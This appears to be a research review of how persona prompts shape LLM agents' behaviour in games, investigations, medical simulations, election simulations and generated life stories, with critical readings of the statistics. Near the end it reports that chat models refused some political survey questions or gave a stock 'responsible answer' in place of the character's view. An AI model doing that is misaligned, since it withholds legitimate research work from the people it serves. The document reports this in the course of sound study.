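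Playing style followed the prompts unevenly. The aggressive persona scored highest on the measure of attacking play, although its moves were less accurate than those of the neutral persona. The defensive persona stood out mainly for the quality of its moves, 70.5% of which a chess search program rated good or best. Good moves are not necessarily defensive, and if a persona makes a model play better, it has changed the model's behaviour in a way that nobody asked for.

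Persona prompts sometimes shift behavior in the opposite direction from the one intended. *LUDOBENCH* (Jain and Kumar, 2026) tested six models on Ludo, a board game where players race their pieces home and can send an opponent's piece back to the start by landing on it. In positions where the player could either capture a piece or move one of their own to a safe square, telling Claude 3.5 Haiku to play safely raised its capture rate from 66% to 88%. The test included only 40 such positions. Capturing a piece also removes a threat, so it may have been a defensible way to play safely, although the researchers meant the opposite. Across all six models, most personas had weak effects, and the strongest effect overall came from a persona with a concrete goal, advancing towards home.

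A model's explanations are also an unreliable check. *Persona Vectors in Games* describes experiments that changed models' internal activations to make them more altruistic or forgiving. The models' choices and justifications both shifted, but sometimes in different ways.

### People are inconsistent too

Questionnaires also predict people's behaviour imperfectly, so it may be unfair to fault language models for the same gap. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to *The Personality Illusion* by the same group, addresses this objection. In people, the correlation between a broad trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds 0.20. A stated intention to do a particular thing predicts behaviour much better, with an average correlation of about 0.47.

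The first study's comparison with humans was limited, because Han and colleagues did not test people on the same tasks and took from the psychological literature only the direction in which each trait should push behaviour. A rough calculation gives a fairer standard. If agreeableness were the only predictor in their regression, a coefficient of 4 would mean that the persona raised self-reported agreeableness by about 2.5 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.2, typical of people, sycophancy should then rise by about half a standard deviation. The observed coefficients correspond to shifts of between −0.05 and 0.32 standard deviations. The models fell short of even this standard, but by much less than the contrast between coefficients of 4 and 0 suggests.

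*ActTraitBench* compares models directly with people, who answered the same questionnaire and faced the same decisions. The overall gap, which is the average squared difference between self-report and decision on the five traits, was 0.445 for people. Without a persona, 11 of the 14 models had a larger gap, up to 2.17 for MiniMax-M2.5, but GPT-4o had a smaller one (0.283). The smallest gap, 0.189, was Qwen3-1.7B's. Its scores mostly stayed near the middle of the scale, so a small gap can also mean that a model has hardly any distinct traits.

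The two studies of strategy games can't answer the objection. Licato and colleagues had no human players and acknowledge that their results match personality types only on the surface, and the chess study judged moves against a search program. None of the studies includes a group of people playing an assigned character. A good actor told to be cautious in the card game would presumably turn fewer cards, whatever their own personality.

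Kocielnik and colleagues tested 11 models to see whether statements about the task itself, such as an intention to flip cards carefully, would predict behaviour better. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the answers predicted behaviour about as well as people's intentions do, with an average correlation of 0.40 for risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty. On a fourth task, which measured implicit bias, models that stated fairer intentions gave more stereotyped answers. Big Five scores still predicted almost none of the models' behaviour.

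Much of the success with specific questions came from the models having the answers in view. In separate conversations, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour fell from 0.47 to −0.07 for sycophancy, but only from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clear positive link overall. Adding personas made self-reports more consistent across conversations in three quarters of the cases, but did not restore the link to behaviour in any of the other nine models. These personas were general character descriptions, so many probably contained little about risk or honesty.

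Broad questionnaires also predict behaviour poorly in ordinary agent work. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) analysed 27,803 records of 80 models doing tasks such as software engineering and research, with no assigned personas. They summarized each model's behaviour on six dimensions, including how much it planned and how energetic its language was. The average absolute correlation between these dimensions and the models' Big Five self-reports was 0.11, about what unrelated measures would produce by chance with this many models. Extraversion and energetic language, which should be related, had a correlation of only 0.07.

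## The same persona in a medical, a technical and a crime story

A persona may affect an agent's behaviour differently in different tasks. This is hard to test with tasks like the card game and the moral dilemmas, because they differ in rules as well as subject. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, kept the rules nearly constant and changed the story. They gave LLM agents the same ten personas in a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a diamond theft, and found that the story influenced the agents' actions far more than the persona did.

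### Three games with the same rules

The medical game comes from *Crystal Island*, which teaches microbiology to American eighth-graders. *Integrating Learning, Problem Solving, and Engagement in Narrative-Centered Learning Environments* (Rowe, Shores and colleagues, 2011) describes how a visitor to a remote research camp talks to patients, a nurse and a cook, reads posters and books about germs, and tests food in a laboratory to find the source of the illness, which is contaminated milk.

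Wang and colleagues rebuilt this game with four stages, in which the agent identifies the category of disease, the disease, its source and the treatment. They then wrote two more games with the same structure. In the technical game, a support engineer identifies the category of problem, the fault, the root cause and the fix. In the crime game, a detective in a Victorian mansion identifies the category of crime, the suspect, the location and the method.

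Each game has six locations, seven scenarios and the same four types of action. Each turn, the agent chooses from a menu whether to read a document, talk to a character, run a test or move to another location. In each stage, it has a limited number of turns and can use each document, character or test only once, so it has to be selective. After each stage, the program clears the agent's context and passes on only its answer, which leaves little room for persona drift.

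Each persona describes a way of learning in about 80 words, with a short reminder at each stage. For example, the social learner prefers conversation, the hands-on learner prefers doing and testing, and the big-picture learner looks for overall patterns and skims the details. Only the role label (student, engineer or detective) and the names of the resources changed across the three games. Wang and colleagues left out job roles and direct orders such as "always read before talking" because they wanted to test the kind of general description that developers often write.

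They used Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o and a model they call GPT-4o-OSS-120B, presumably gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two open models in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025). Each model played each scenario three times with each persona, for a total of 1,890 sessions (3 models × 3 games × 10 personas × 7 scenarios × 3 runs).

### How much the story explained

A factor's share of variance is the fraction of the total variation in a measure that is associated with differences in that factor. The invented numbers below show how often two personas talk in two of the stories, as a percentage of their actions.

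| Persona | Medical story | Technical story | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social learner | 45 | 15 | 30 |
| Careful reader | 35 | 5 | 20 |
| Average | 40 | 10 | 25 |

The story averages are 15 points away from the overall average of 25, and the persona averages are 5 points away. Variance uses squared distances, so the story contributes 225 and the persona 25. Together they make up all the variance in the table, so the story explains 90% of it and the persona 10%. The persona still matters a lot to anyone who uses the agent only for technical support, because there the social learner talks three times as often as the careful reader.

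In the real data, the story explained 5 to 31 times as much variance as the persona in how much the agents read, talked and tested. The persona explained more than the story only for how much Llama moved between locations, at 25% versus 21%. These ratios depend on which stories and personas the researchers chose. The personas were ten ways of learning, which are fairly similar to one another, and adding one that refused to speak to anyone would have raised the persona's share.

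The next table gives the percentage of actions of each type, as a range across the three models. Most of the remaining actions were moves.

| Story | Reading | Talking | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 21–27 | 29–39 | 3–6 |
| Technical | 52–63 | 6–8 | 4–7 |
| Crime | 36–46 | 14–21 | 14–19 |

All three models talked most in the medical story, read most in the technical one and tested most in the crime one. Even in the crime story, the agents read at least twice as often as they tested.

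### Habits that come with a setting

Wang and colleagues call these habits narrative priors and attribute them to the models' training text. They suggest that this text links medicine with consultation, IT with documentation and crime with forensic work. If they are right, this is stereotype completion based on a setting instead of a social group. In the formula from the first section, the story is part of the situation *s*, so it can change the weights on decision rules even when the available actions stay the same.

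The agents might also have adapted sensibly to three games that reward different actions. To check, the researchers measured whether each habit correlated with success.

| Habit | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in the technical story | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Talking in the medical story | 0.18 | −0.29 | −0.13 |
| Testing in the crime story | −0.14 | 0.04 | −0.25 |

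Reading did correlate with success in the technical story. The other two habits tended to correlate with failure, but each in only two of the three models, and the correlations were weak. The strongest, −0.29, accounts for only about 8% of the variance in success. An agent might also talk more because it is already stuck. The correlations make it unlikely that the models had found the best strategy for each game, but they don't establish that stereotypes caused the habits.

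The games themselves could also explain some of the differences. The technical game has five characters and the medical game seven, but that gap is far too small to explain why GPT-4o talked more than four times as often in the medical game. Testing is harder to compare, partly because Wang and colleagues list how many characters and documents each game has, but not how many tests are possible. A "test" also means verifying an alibi in the crime game and testing an object in the medical game, and an agent could have good reasons to do one more often than the other.

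Predicting the habit in a new setting is a better test of the stereotype explanation. The researchers built a fourth game, in which a kitchen inspector investigates a problem with a dish. They reasoned that texts about cooking often involve people working together, so they preregistered the prediction that agents would talk more in this game than the average for the first three. GPT-4o spent 21.3% of its actions talking, against an average of 17.7%. The prediction was correct but not very demanding, because the technical game (6.2%) lowers the average so much that the crime game (18.3%) is also above it. Wang and colleagues did not measure how often writing about cooking mentions conversation, so the link to training text remains a plausible guess.

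Some of this variation may be desirable, since people also behave differently in different settings. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) gave agents identical trait descriptions in small talk, a negotiation, a group decision and a conversation with someone in distress. The traits were clearest in small talk and the group decision. They compare this variation to the way a person's behaviour changes with the occasion. On this view, a sociable engineer who reads a lot of documentation at work is still in character.

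### Strong personas within one story

Personas had large effects when the story stayed the same. In the technical story, they explained up to 64% of the variance in behaviour, and within a single game, success rates ranged from 0% with some personas to 100% with others. So a developer who needs an agent for only one kind of job has good reason to care about its persona.

Newer models also respond strongly to personas within a fixed story. Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Consistent but Biased*, simulated a spine surgery department in which seven agents discussed 20 published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck. They kept the reports on each case identical in every run and changed only the prompts of the chair, who makes the decision, and the deputy. They wrote each persona once as rules of conduct and once as personality traits. DeepSeek V4 Pro played both the chair and the deputy.

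| Chair's persona | "Operate now", persona written as rules (%) | "Operate now", persona written as traits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Autocratic | 93 | 77.5 |
| Avoidant | 2 | 15 |

With no persona, the chair chose to operate now in 57% of runs. The trait descriptions kept 57% of the autocratic effect and 76% of the avoidant one. When GPT-5.6-terra played the chair and deputy in ten of the cases, personas written as rules again had large effects in the same directions.

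Some behaviours were common only when the prompt named them. The avoidant chair involved the family in the decision in 78% of runs when its rules included this step, but in only 7.5% when the prompt described a person who likes to spread responsibility. The chair did not always follow explicit rules, either. Its rules included a preference for not operating, but it chose treatment without surgery in only 3% of runs. It usually ordered more tests first, and surgery remained the plan in 88% of runs.

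The effects of Wang and colleagues' personas did not carry over well between stories. They trained a classifier to recognize the ten personas from an agent's behaviour in one game and tested it on another. It was right 10.4% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. One error helps explain the low accuracy. After training on the technical game, the classifier labelled 97% of the medical sessions as the social learner. Agents rarely talk in the technical game, so one that talks a lot there probably has the social persona, but nearly every agent talks a lot in the medical game.

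This test shows that the amount a persona talks varies across stories. The social learner could still talk more than the other personas in every story.

### Measuring consistency across stories

Wang and colleagues' Behavioral Consistency Index (BCI) looks for relative differences of this kind. It uses 16 measures of behaviour, including the shares of the four actions, the number of turns per stage and the proportion of characters the agent spoke to. For each game *g*, they averaged each measure *f* over all of a persona *p*'s sessions. They then subtracted the mean for that game and divided by its standard deviation:

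$$\hat{b}_{p,f}^{(g)} = \frac{b_{p,f}^{(g)} - \mu_f^{(g)}}{\sigma_f^{(g)}}$$

A score of 1 for talking means that the persona talked one standard deviation more than average for that game. The 16 scores form the persona's profile in the game, and the index is the average correlation between its profiles over the three pairs of games:

$$\mathrm{BCI}_p = \frac{1}{3} \sum_{(g,\,g')} \mathrm{corr}\left(\hat{b}_p^{(g)}, \hat{b}_p^{(g')}\right)$$

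A persona with an index of 1 stands out in the same ways in every story. An index near 0 means its profile in one story barely predicts its profile in another.

The social learner had the highest average, 0.44, but its scores ranged from 0.80 in Llama to 0.29 in gpt-oss-120b and 0.22 in GPT-4o. When the researchers shuffled the persona labels at random, 5% of the results were above 0.33, and none of the ten personas reached that level in GPT-4o. The confident, decisive persona scored 0.73 in Llama and −0.15 in gpt-oss-120b. Consistency therefore depends on the model as well as the persona, and a persona that works across settings in one model may not work across them in the model that replaces it.

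Wang and colleagues attribute high scores on the index to behavioural anchors, which are measures on which a persona's score is more than 0.3 standard deviations from the average, in the same direction, in all three games. The social learner had six anchors in Llama, and the big-picture learner had none. Across the 30 combinations of model and persona, the number of anchors explained 65% of the variance in the index. However, the number of anchors and the index are calculated from the same scores, and a persona that differs from the average in the same direction in every game will almost inevitably have similar profiles across the games.

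Concrete wording does not fully explain consistent behaviour either. The quick, intuitive persona contains none of the action words on the researchers' list but ranked second for consistency, perhaps because skimming and moving on is distinctive in any story. The coverage-focused persona contains four of these words but ranked ninth. Its instruction is to examine every resource once, which gives the agent no reason to prefer one type of action to another.

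The researchers suggest using the index to choose personas for a new setting. When they kept the five most consistent personas from two games, the classifier's average accuracy in the third game rose from about 11% to 23%, and with the top three it reached about 36%. Most of this gain may come from having fewer personas to choose from, since guessing is right 20% of the time among five and 33% among three. But random sets of five reached only 13.1%, which would be worse than guessing if the classifier had just five options, so it is hard to judge how much the selection helped.

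### Taking out "conversation" and "discussion"

To test whether concrete words cause consistency, Wang and colleagues rewrote the social learner's persona in abstract language. They changed "strongly prefers learning through conversation and discussion" to "values collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making". GPT-4o played 63 sessions with each version. The index fell from 0.22 to 0.01 (95% confidence interval for the change, −0.38 to −0.04).

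| Pair of stories | Original | Abstract | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical and technical | −0.23 | −0.18 | +0.05 |
| Medical and crime | 0.13 | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| Technical and crime | 0.76 | 0.22 | −0.54 |
| Average | 0.22 | 0.01 | −0.21 |

Most of the fall came from one pair of stories. The researchers describe the fall as a 95% reduction, but the original score was within the range that shuffled labels often produce. They also note that their anchor analysis predicted a drop of 0.22 for the loss of two anchors, but they counted the two deleted words as anchors for this prediction, whereas the analysis had counted measures of behaviour.

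The results for talking are more convincing. With the original persona, GPT-4o talked 0.31 standard deviations more than average in the medical story, 0.88 more in the technical one and 0.72 more in the crime one. With the abstract version, the differences were 0.12, 0.34 and 0.15. The abstract persona still increased talking in every story, as intended, but by less than half as much.

Abstractness may not be the only cause. The new version also uses obscure phrases, such as "intersubjective knowledge construction". The original reminder at each stage told the agent to "start with conversations to get oriented", which is practically an instruction, and the new version replaced it with a request for "collaborative sense-making". Testing a plain but general description, such as "enjoys working closely with other people", would separate the effect of abstract wording from the effects of jargon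 and a missing instruction.

A similar rewrite of the coverage-focused persona lowered its index from 0.862 to 0.370, far more than chance would explain. This looks like a strong replication, but the starting figure is puzzling because the same persona had an index of about zero in GPT-4o in Wang and colleagues' main results. They do not explain the discrepancy.

### Quotas and coded action names

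Vague wording in the personas can't be the whole reason the story affected the agent's actions, because the story still had an effect when the instructions were explicit. The researchers replaced the personas with directives that at least 60% of actions be of one type, and GPT-4o played another 63 sessions. The required action became more common in eight of the nine combinations of directive and game, sometimes by a very large margin. But its share still differed between the games by 17 to 27 percentage points, compared with 13 to 33 points without a directive.

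The directive to test had no effect in the crime story. Wang and colleagues say the story already prompted so much testing that the directive couldn't add more, but tests made up only 19% of GPT-4o's actions there in the main experiment. More likely, the agent ran out of tests, since it could use each one only once per stage. Such limits could also explain some of the other differences between games, so the result doesn't show that the stories made the agent disobey.

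A quota is also an incomplete decision rule because it specifies how often to talk but not when. The researchers did not test an order that links actions to situations, such as one to question everyone in a room before opening a document.

To test whether the models were reacting to the words "read" and "talk" in the menu, the researchers replaced the verbs with codes such as ACTION_ALPHA and ran 21 sessions with GPT-4o, seven per game. Talking rose from 31% to 52% of actions in the medical story, and reading stayed at about 59% in the technical story. Testing rose from 18% to 32% in the crime story, though that change could easily be chance. The habits therefore do not depend on the verbs, but the verbs do have some influence, because reading in the medical story fell from 29% to 4%.

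Labels matter much more when they are all that distinguishes the actions. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) had models choose repeatedly among three actions with different rewards, which they had to discover by trial. A model scores 0 if it always chooses the best action and 1 if it always chooses the worst. Qwen3-32B scored 0.00 when the labels "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest" matched the rewards, and 0.79 when "Highest" and "Lowest" were swapped. With random strings as labels it scored 0.16, close to the 0.15 of a standard algorithm that ignores labels.

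Meaningless labels removed most of the bias in this simple game but not in the investigations, where the model still had the story. The codes there replaced only the verbs, so the menu may also have named the nurse or poster each option referred to.

### Other tasks and newer models

All of Wang and colleagues' games, including the cooking one, are step-by-step investigations, so the results may not apply to negotiation, planning or teamwork. Each game also has an entirely different setting, which is a bigger change than adding moral or risk language to a single game. The models are also old, with the newest, gpt-oss-120b, dating from August 2025.

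Newer models are not necessarily less sensitive to context. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) asked 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to choose between standard and premium versions of everyday products. A sentence of context presented the purchase either as a pleasure, such as a small treat, or as a practical necessity, such as an ordinary purchase. On average, the models chose the premium version more than twice as often when the purchase was presented as a pleasure. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were more sensitive to the context than Qwen3-32B, and a reasoning phase did not reliably reduce the effect in the four Qwen3 models they tested with one.

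The careful buyer from the first section might likewise choose a different kettle for a treat than for a routine replacement. That could be reasonable, because mentioning a treat hints at what the buyer wants. The investigation stories contain no such hint about whether to talk or read, so Sun and colleagues' results are only indirect evidence that current models would show the same habits in those stories.

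## Generated life stories and the simulated elections they distort

A simulated national election needs thousands of voters, so researchers often have a language model write the personas as well. The model then fills gaps twice, first when it invents a life for each voter and again when it decides how someone with that life would vote.

In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how generated personas affect simulated American presidential elections. They compared four levels of persona, each with a larger share of generated content than the last. The voter in the table is imaginary.

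| Level | Content | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Basic demographics | Census | Woman, 46, lives in Ohio |
| Objective table | Factual attributes | Language model | School secretary |
| Subjective table | Attitudes and tastes | Language model | Values education and community |
| Descriptive | Free life story | Language model | Several sentences about her childhood, work and hopes |

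Each state had 1,000 personas. The model chose a candidate as each of them, and the candidate with the most votes won the state.

With Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, the census personas came closest to the real maps of 2016, 2020 and 2024. As the generated share of each persona grew, more states went to the Democrats. In the most extreme set-up, the Democratic candidate won every state. In reality, Republicans won 30 states in 2016, 25 in 2020 and 31 in 2024.

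No Democrat got more than 27% of the vote in Wyoming in any of these elections, so a simulation in which Wyoming votes Democratic is wrong by more than 20 points there. That error is too large to come from chance alone, which can move a candidate's share by about three points with 1,000 personas. A map of winners can exaggerate an error of that smaller size, because three points is enough to flip a close state and change its colour.

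Llama's training text must have included the 2016 and 2020 election results many times, but the simulated voters evidently contradicted them anyway.

Most of the models Li and colleagues tried besides Llama also drifted left, but Yi-34B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, drifted right. The direction of the error therefore depends on the model, and a researcher can't correct for it by moving every result a fixed distance to the right. All of these models are now old, and the size of the drift may be different in current ones.

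Some of the lean occurs even without invented biographies. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) gave models personas based on the attributes of real politicians, and the models' predicted votes still leaned to the centre-left. But a constant lean in the voting model would not explain why Llama's results changed with the level of persona, so the added text must have mattered too.

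### How likely details add up

Li and colleagues attribute the drift to the upbeat, community-minded tone of the generated personas. A model may well associate the Democrats with a cheerful volunteer who cares about her neighbours.

There is also a statistical reason to expect generated life stories to distort simulated elections, though the experiments did not isolate it. A language model tends to write likely details, and likely details often go together. The table below uses invented numbers to describe 100 voters with the same census attributes.

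| Job | Weekends | Voters | Democratic votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Volunteers | 40 | 32 |
| Teacher | Hunts | 15 | 6 |
| Driver | Volunteers | 15 | 6 |
| Driver | Hunts | 30 | 3 |

The Democrat gets 47 votes and loses. Suppose a model has to invent a job and a hobby for each voter. Teaching is the likelier job, at 55%, and among teachers, volunteering is the likelier hobby, at 73% (40 out of 55). A model that always picks the likeliest detail will therefore describe all 100 voters as teachers who volunteer, although only 40 of the real voters are.

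The same model then reads these personas and votes. Among real teachers who volunteer, 80% vote Democratic. The Democrat therefore gets 80 of the 100 votes if the model matches that proportion, and all 100 if it always picks the most likely vote.

Real models choose at random and are rarely this extreme, but a much milder bias can change the winner. Suppose the model squares the odds, treating a 55 to 45 chance as roughly 60 to 40. If it does this for both details and then votes in the right proportions, the Democrat wins with 51 votes. With other numbers, the same process would favour the Republican.

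When the model votes, nothing in the prompt distinguishes the census facts from the details the model invented. For example, a voter's volunteering counts as evidence about her, even though the model made it up from her age, sex and state. It can't add any information about a real voter beyond those attributes.

Inventing details is not always harmful. If the model had written the four types of voter in the right proportions, the total would still have been 47. The election simulation in *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026) aims for something like this by assigning jobs and news habits with probabilities that depend on census demographics. A 25-year-old graduate in Seoul is therefore more likely than an 80-year-old in a rural province to be an office worker who reads portal news. The result still depends on whether those probabilities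 are accurate.

### When a group regularity is information

If 70% of a group votes Democratic, "Democrat" is the best guess about a member we know nothing else about. But a simulation that makes this guess for every member predicts a 100% Democratic vote, which is 30 percentage points too high. Relying on the group figure is also a mistake when we know something more relevant about the person, such as how they voted last time.

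Another error is to confuse what is distinctive about a group with what is common in it. *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of red hair, which about 10% of people of Irish descent have, compared with less than 2% of people worldwide. Red hair is therefore some evidence that a person is Irish, but a model that gives every Irish persona red hair will be wrong for about nine in ten of them.

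To measure such exaggeration, they used a formula from research on human stereotypes:

$$\text{predicted mean} = (1+\gamma) \times \text{group's mean} - \gamma \times \text{other group's mean}$$

If *γ* is 0, the prediction is accurate. Suppose Republicans average 5 on a seven-point scale and Democrats average 3. With *γ* = 0.5, the prediction for Republicans is 1.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 3 = 6. This prediction correctly puts Republicans above Democrats but exaggerates the difference.

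Jeoung and colleagues asked models including GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Qwen2.5-72B where the two American parties stand on issues such as health insurance. The models often placed the parties further apart than the parties' supporters placed themselves. This alone is weak evidence of stereotyping, since a party's position could be more extreme than its average supporter's. But the models also exaggerated more than people who answered the same question about the parties, which is stronger evidence.

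### Caricature in GPT-4's forum posts

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) was an early attempt to measure stereotyping in free text. It defines a caricature as a simulation that individuates and exaggerates. A simulation individuates if a reader could tell it apart from the model's default response, and it exaggerates if the persona's typical features crowd out the topic.

In one experiment, GPT-4 wrote online forum posts as 15 personas, such as "a nonbinary person", on topics that ranged from health to overcoming a fear of driving. It wrote 100 posts for each combination of persona and topic. It also wrote posts as an unspecified "person" on each topic, and as each persona with no topic given.

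The test for individuation is a classifier trained to distinguish the persona's posts from the unspecified person's. For exaggeration, each set of posts is scored from 0, if the posts resemble what the unspecified person writes about the topic, to 1, if they resemble what the persona writes when there is no topic. When GPT-4 wrote about computers and electronics as a nonbinary person, for example, it mostly discussed identity.

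The classifier could tell every persona from the default more often than chance. Some difference is reasonable, because people in different groups have different opinions on some topics. The exaggeration scores were highest for the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. They were also higher for broad topics than for specific ones, probably because a prompt with only a broad topic such as "health" leaves the model more to fill in from the persona.

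The method misses some stereotypes. The woman persona had low caricature scores, although its posts contained gender stereotypes. For example, GPT-4 wrote a happy review of a new vacuum cleaner when it was given no topic. Posts without a topic set the top of the scale, so the score measures how closely other posts resemble them, not whether the no-topic posts are stereotyped. Cheng and colleagues also had no posts by real people for comparison, so the scores don't measure how much of a persona's distinctive content was inaccurate.

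### Filling in a life from three facts

Newer models still invent a lot about people. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about an imaginary user, such as "I work as a software engineer at a startup in Seattle." The models then did six tasks for the user, including writing a dating profile, suggesting a birthday gift and describing the user's home.

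Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of the 12, extracted every claim about the user and judged whether the three facts supported it. A claim counted as unsupported if it relied on a group stereotype or had no basis at all. On a sample of 400 claims, a human annotator agreed with the judge 95% of the time about whether a claim was supported.

On average, 41.6% of the claims were unsupported, ranging from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B. Each user also had a hidden profile of 15 attributes. The judge counted a claim as unsupported even if it happened to match this profile, so these percentages are not error rates.

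About a quarter of the unsupported claims were stereotypes, such as giving the software engineer a modern, functional apartment. The rest were inventions with no recognizable source.

The models made more unsupported claims about people who fitted a stereotype than about people who defied one.

| Type of user | Stereotypes (%) | Other inventions (%) | Total unsupported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical | 12.7 | 32.1 | 44.8 |
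| Neutral | 12.0 | 31.8 | 43.9 |
| Counter-stereotypical | 7.6 | 29.4 | 37.0 |

This pattern held for all 12 models. An unusual person's three facts may block the usual associations. One counter-stereotypical user is a male kindergarten teacher who knits and has just lifted 500 pounds, and few stock characters fit that description. His facts may also be more useful for writing a profile or choosing a gift. The study can't separate these explanations because the two groups had different facts.

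The task made a larger difference. Only 27.0% of the claims were unsupported when the models chose a gift, compared with 57.8% when they described the user's home. A stated hobby can be enough to choose a gift, but the models had to invent details such as furniture to describe a home. When the researchers asked the models to list what they could infer from the three facts, the judge faulted only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences. The models can evidently tell, to a large extent, what the facts support, but they go beyond the facts when a task requires more detail. Writing a whole life story from a few census attributes requires far more detail than those attributes provide.

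Invented details can also persist. In a small pilot with two users, GPT-5.5 kept a memory that grew to about 125 inferred attributes over eight rounds of conversation. It recorded an "urban professional lifestyle" in the second round and kept that entry even after the user mentioned a first trip to a big city for fun. The prompt encouraged the models to keep old entries but allowed them to remove any that a new message contradicted.

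### Different personas, similar answers

Judging one persona at a time can't show whether a thousand personas are as varied as a thousand people. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined whole populations. It created 1,144 personas by combining 26 attributes, including age, country, politics and hobbies, and had eight models answer a 44-question personality test as each persona. It then compared their answers with those of the Twin-2K-500 participants.

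A set of 44 answers can be treated as a point in a 44-dimensional space, where people who answer alike are close together. The researchers measured the shape of each cloud of points in three ways.

Coverage is the share of people who have at least one persona nearby, where "nearby" means within the distance of that person's closest human neighbours. Uniformity shows whether the points form clumps. It compares the distance from random locations to the nearest persona with the distance from personas to each other:

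$$H = \frac{\text{total distance from random locations}}{\text{total distance from random locations} + \text{total distance between neighbouring personas}}$$

If the points are scattered at random, the two totals are about equal and *H* is about 0.5. If they form tight clumps, neighbouring personas are very close together and *H* approaches 1.

Complexity estimates how many independent ways the answers vary. If all the points lay along a line, doubling the radius around one point would include about twice as many neighbours. On a flat surface it would include four times as many, and in five dimensions 32 times as many. Complexity is the number of dimensions that fits the observed growth.

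| Population | Coverage | Uniformity (*H*) | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

No model matched people on all three measures. CoSER-Llama-8B, trained on characters from literature, gave the neutral answer 83.7% of the time. MiniMax-M2-Her, another role-play model, gave evenly spread and complex answers, but few were close to any real person's. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 hardly helped, so a larger collection would probably not solve the problem.

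The models that followed their personas most closely also exaggerated the most. Each persona had a low, neutral or high level of each personality trait. In every model that followed these levels closely, the "high" and "low" groups differed by more than six standard deviations, and in Qwen3-32B by 13.7. Xiao and colleagues compare this with differences between groups of people, where two standard deviations would be huge.

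That comparison is too harsh, because these groups are supposed to differ on the trait. If we sorted people by their own scores on a trait that follows a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds would differ by about four standard deviations. Most of the models still exaggerated the difference by that standard, but by a factor of roughly two to three. We should also expect some clumping, because every persona has one of only three levels.

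On 131 moral scenarios, a persona's political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in the models' answers. A persona can therefore have too much influence in one task and almost none in another. The models' rankings also changed, and CoSER-Llama-8B gave the most varied answers. Xiao and colleagues did not test any of the leading proprietary models, which may behave differently.

### Life stories from base models

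One proposed remedy is to generate the stories with base models, which have had pre-training but no post-training. Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*. They argue that chat training replaces the many voices of the training text with a single voice that is often liberal, professional and cautious.

According to Kang and colleagues, chat models asked to write life stories kept writing about young professionals in or near the technology industry, whatever demographics the researchers wanted. In one story written for a Democrat, Alex Rivera, the child of two Seattle teachers, discovers programming at a summer camp, builds a tutoring platform for underserved students, runs half-marathons and plays in an indie band. Chat models also refused some political survey questions or ignored the backstory when they answered. One gave the "responsible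 answer" to a question about closing polling stations, regardless of what the character would have said.

To get more varied life stories, the researchers had base models answer ten open-ended interview questions, starting with "tell me the story of your life". Each prompt included the earlier answers, and a second model rejected new answers that contradicted them or contained stray text such as computer code. This produced about 40,000 stories, averaging about 2,100 words each.

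The filter did not catch everything. In one published example, a songwriter who was born in India and moved to the United States as a child later refers to "white men like myself".

Kang and colleagues then tested whether these personas viewed the two parties the way real partisans do. One test used a Pew survey in which Democrats and Republicans rated each other's morality, intelligence and other traits. The table shows the gap between how the two sides rated Democrats, the same gap in standard deviations, and the distance between the simulated and real answers of each party's supporters (0 means a perfect match). The first three simulations use Mistral-Small as the base model.

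| Method | Gap | Gap in standard deviations | Distance, Democrats | Distance, Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.63 | 2.21 | – | – |
| List of demographics | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.174 | 0.215 |
| Short life stories | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.103 | 0.137 |
| Interview life stories | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.080 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4o with expert analysis | 1.26 | 3.63 | 0.155 | 0.146 |

Given only a list of demographics, Mistral-Small produced almost no hostility between the parties. With life stories, it produced much of the hostility seen in real people. The GPT-4o method, in which the model first analysed a backstory from the viewpoint of experts such as a psychologist, came closest to the real gap in ratings. But its answers varied less than half as much as people's, so it made each party look far more uniform than it is.

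Most of the improvement came from having a life story at all, and the longer interviews helped less consistently. Across three surveys and five base models, the interviews brought simulated Democrats closer to real ones than the short stories did in all 15 comparisons, but did the same for Republicans in only 10. In a separate test with Mistral-Small, the consistency filter reduced the distance from real answers by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans.

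These gains show that invented biographies can make a simulated population more realistic, even though they contain no information about the real respondents. The biographies probably help by making the answers more varied.

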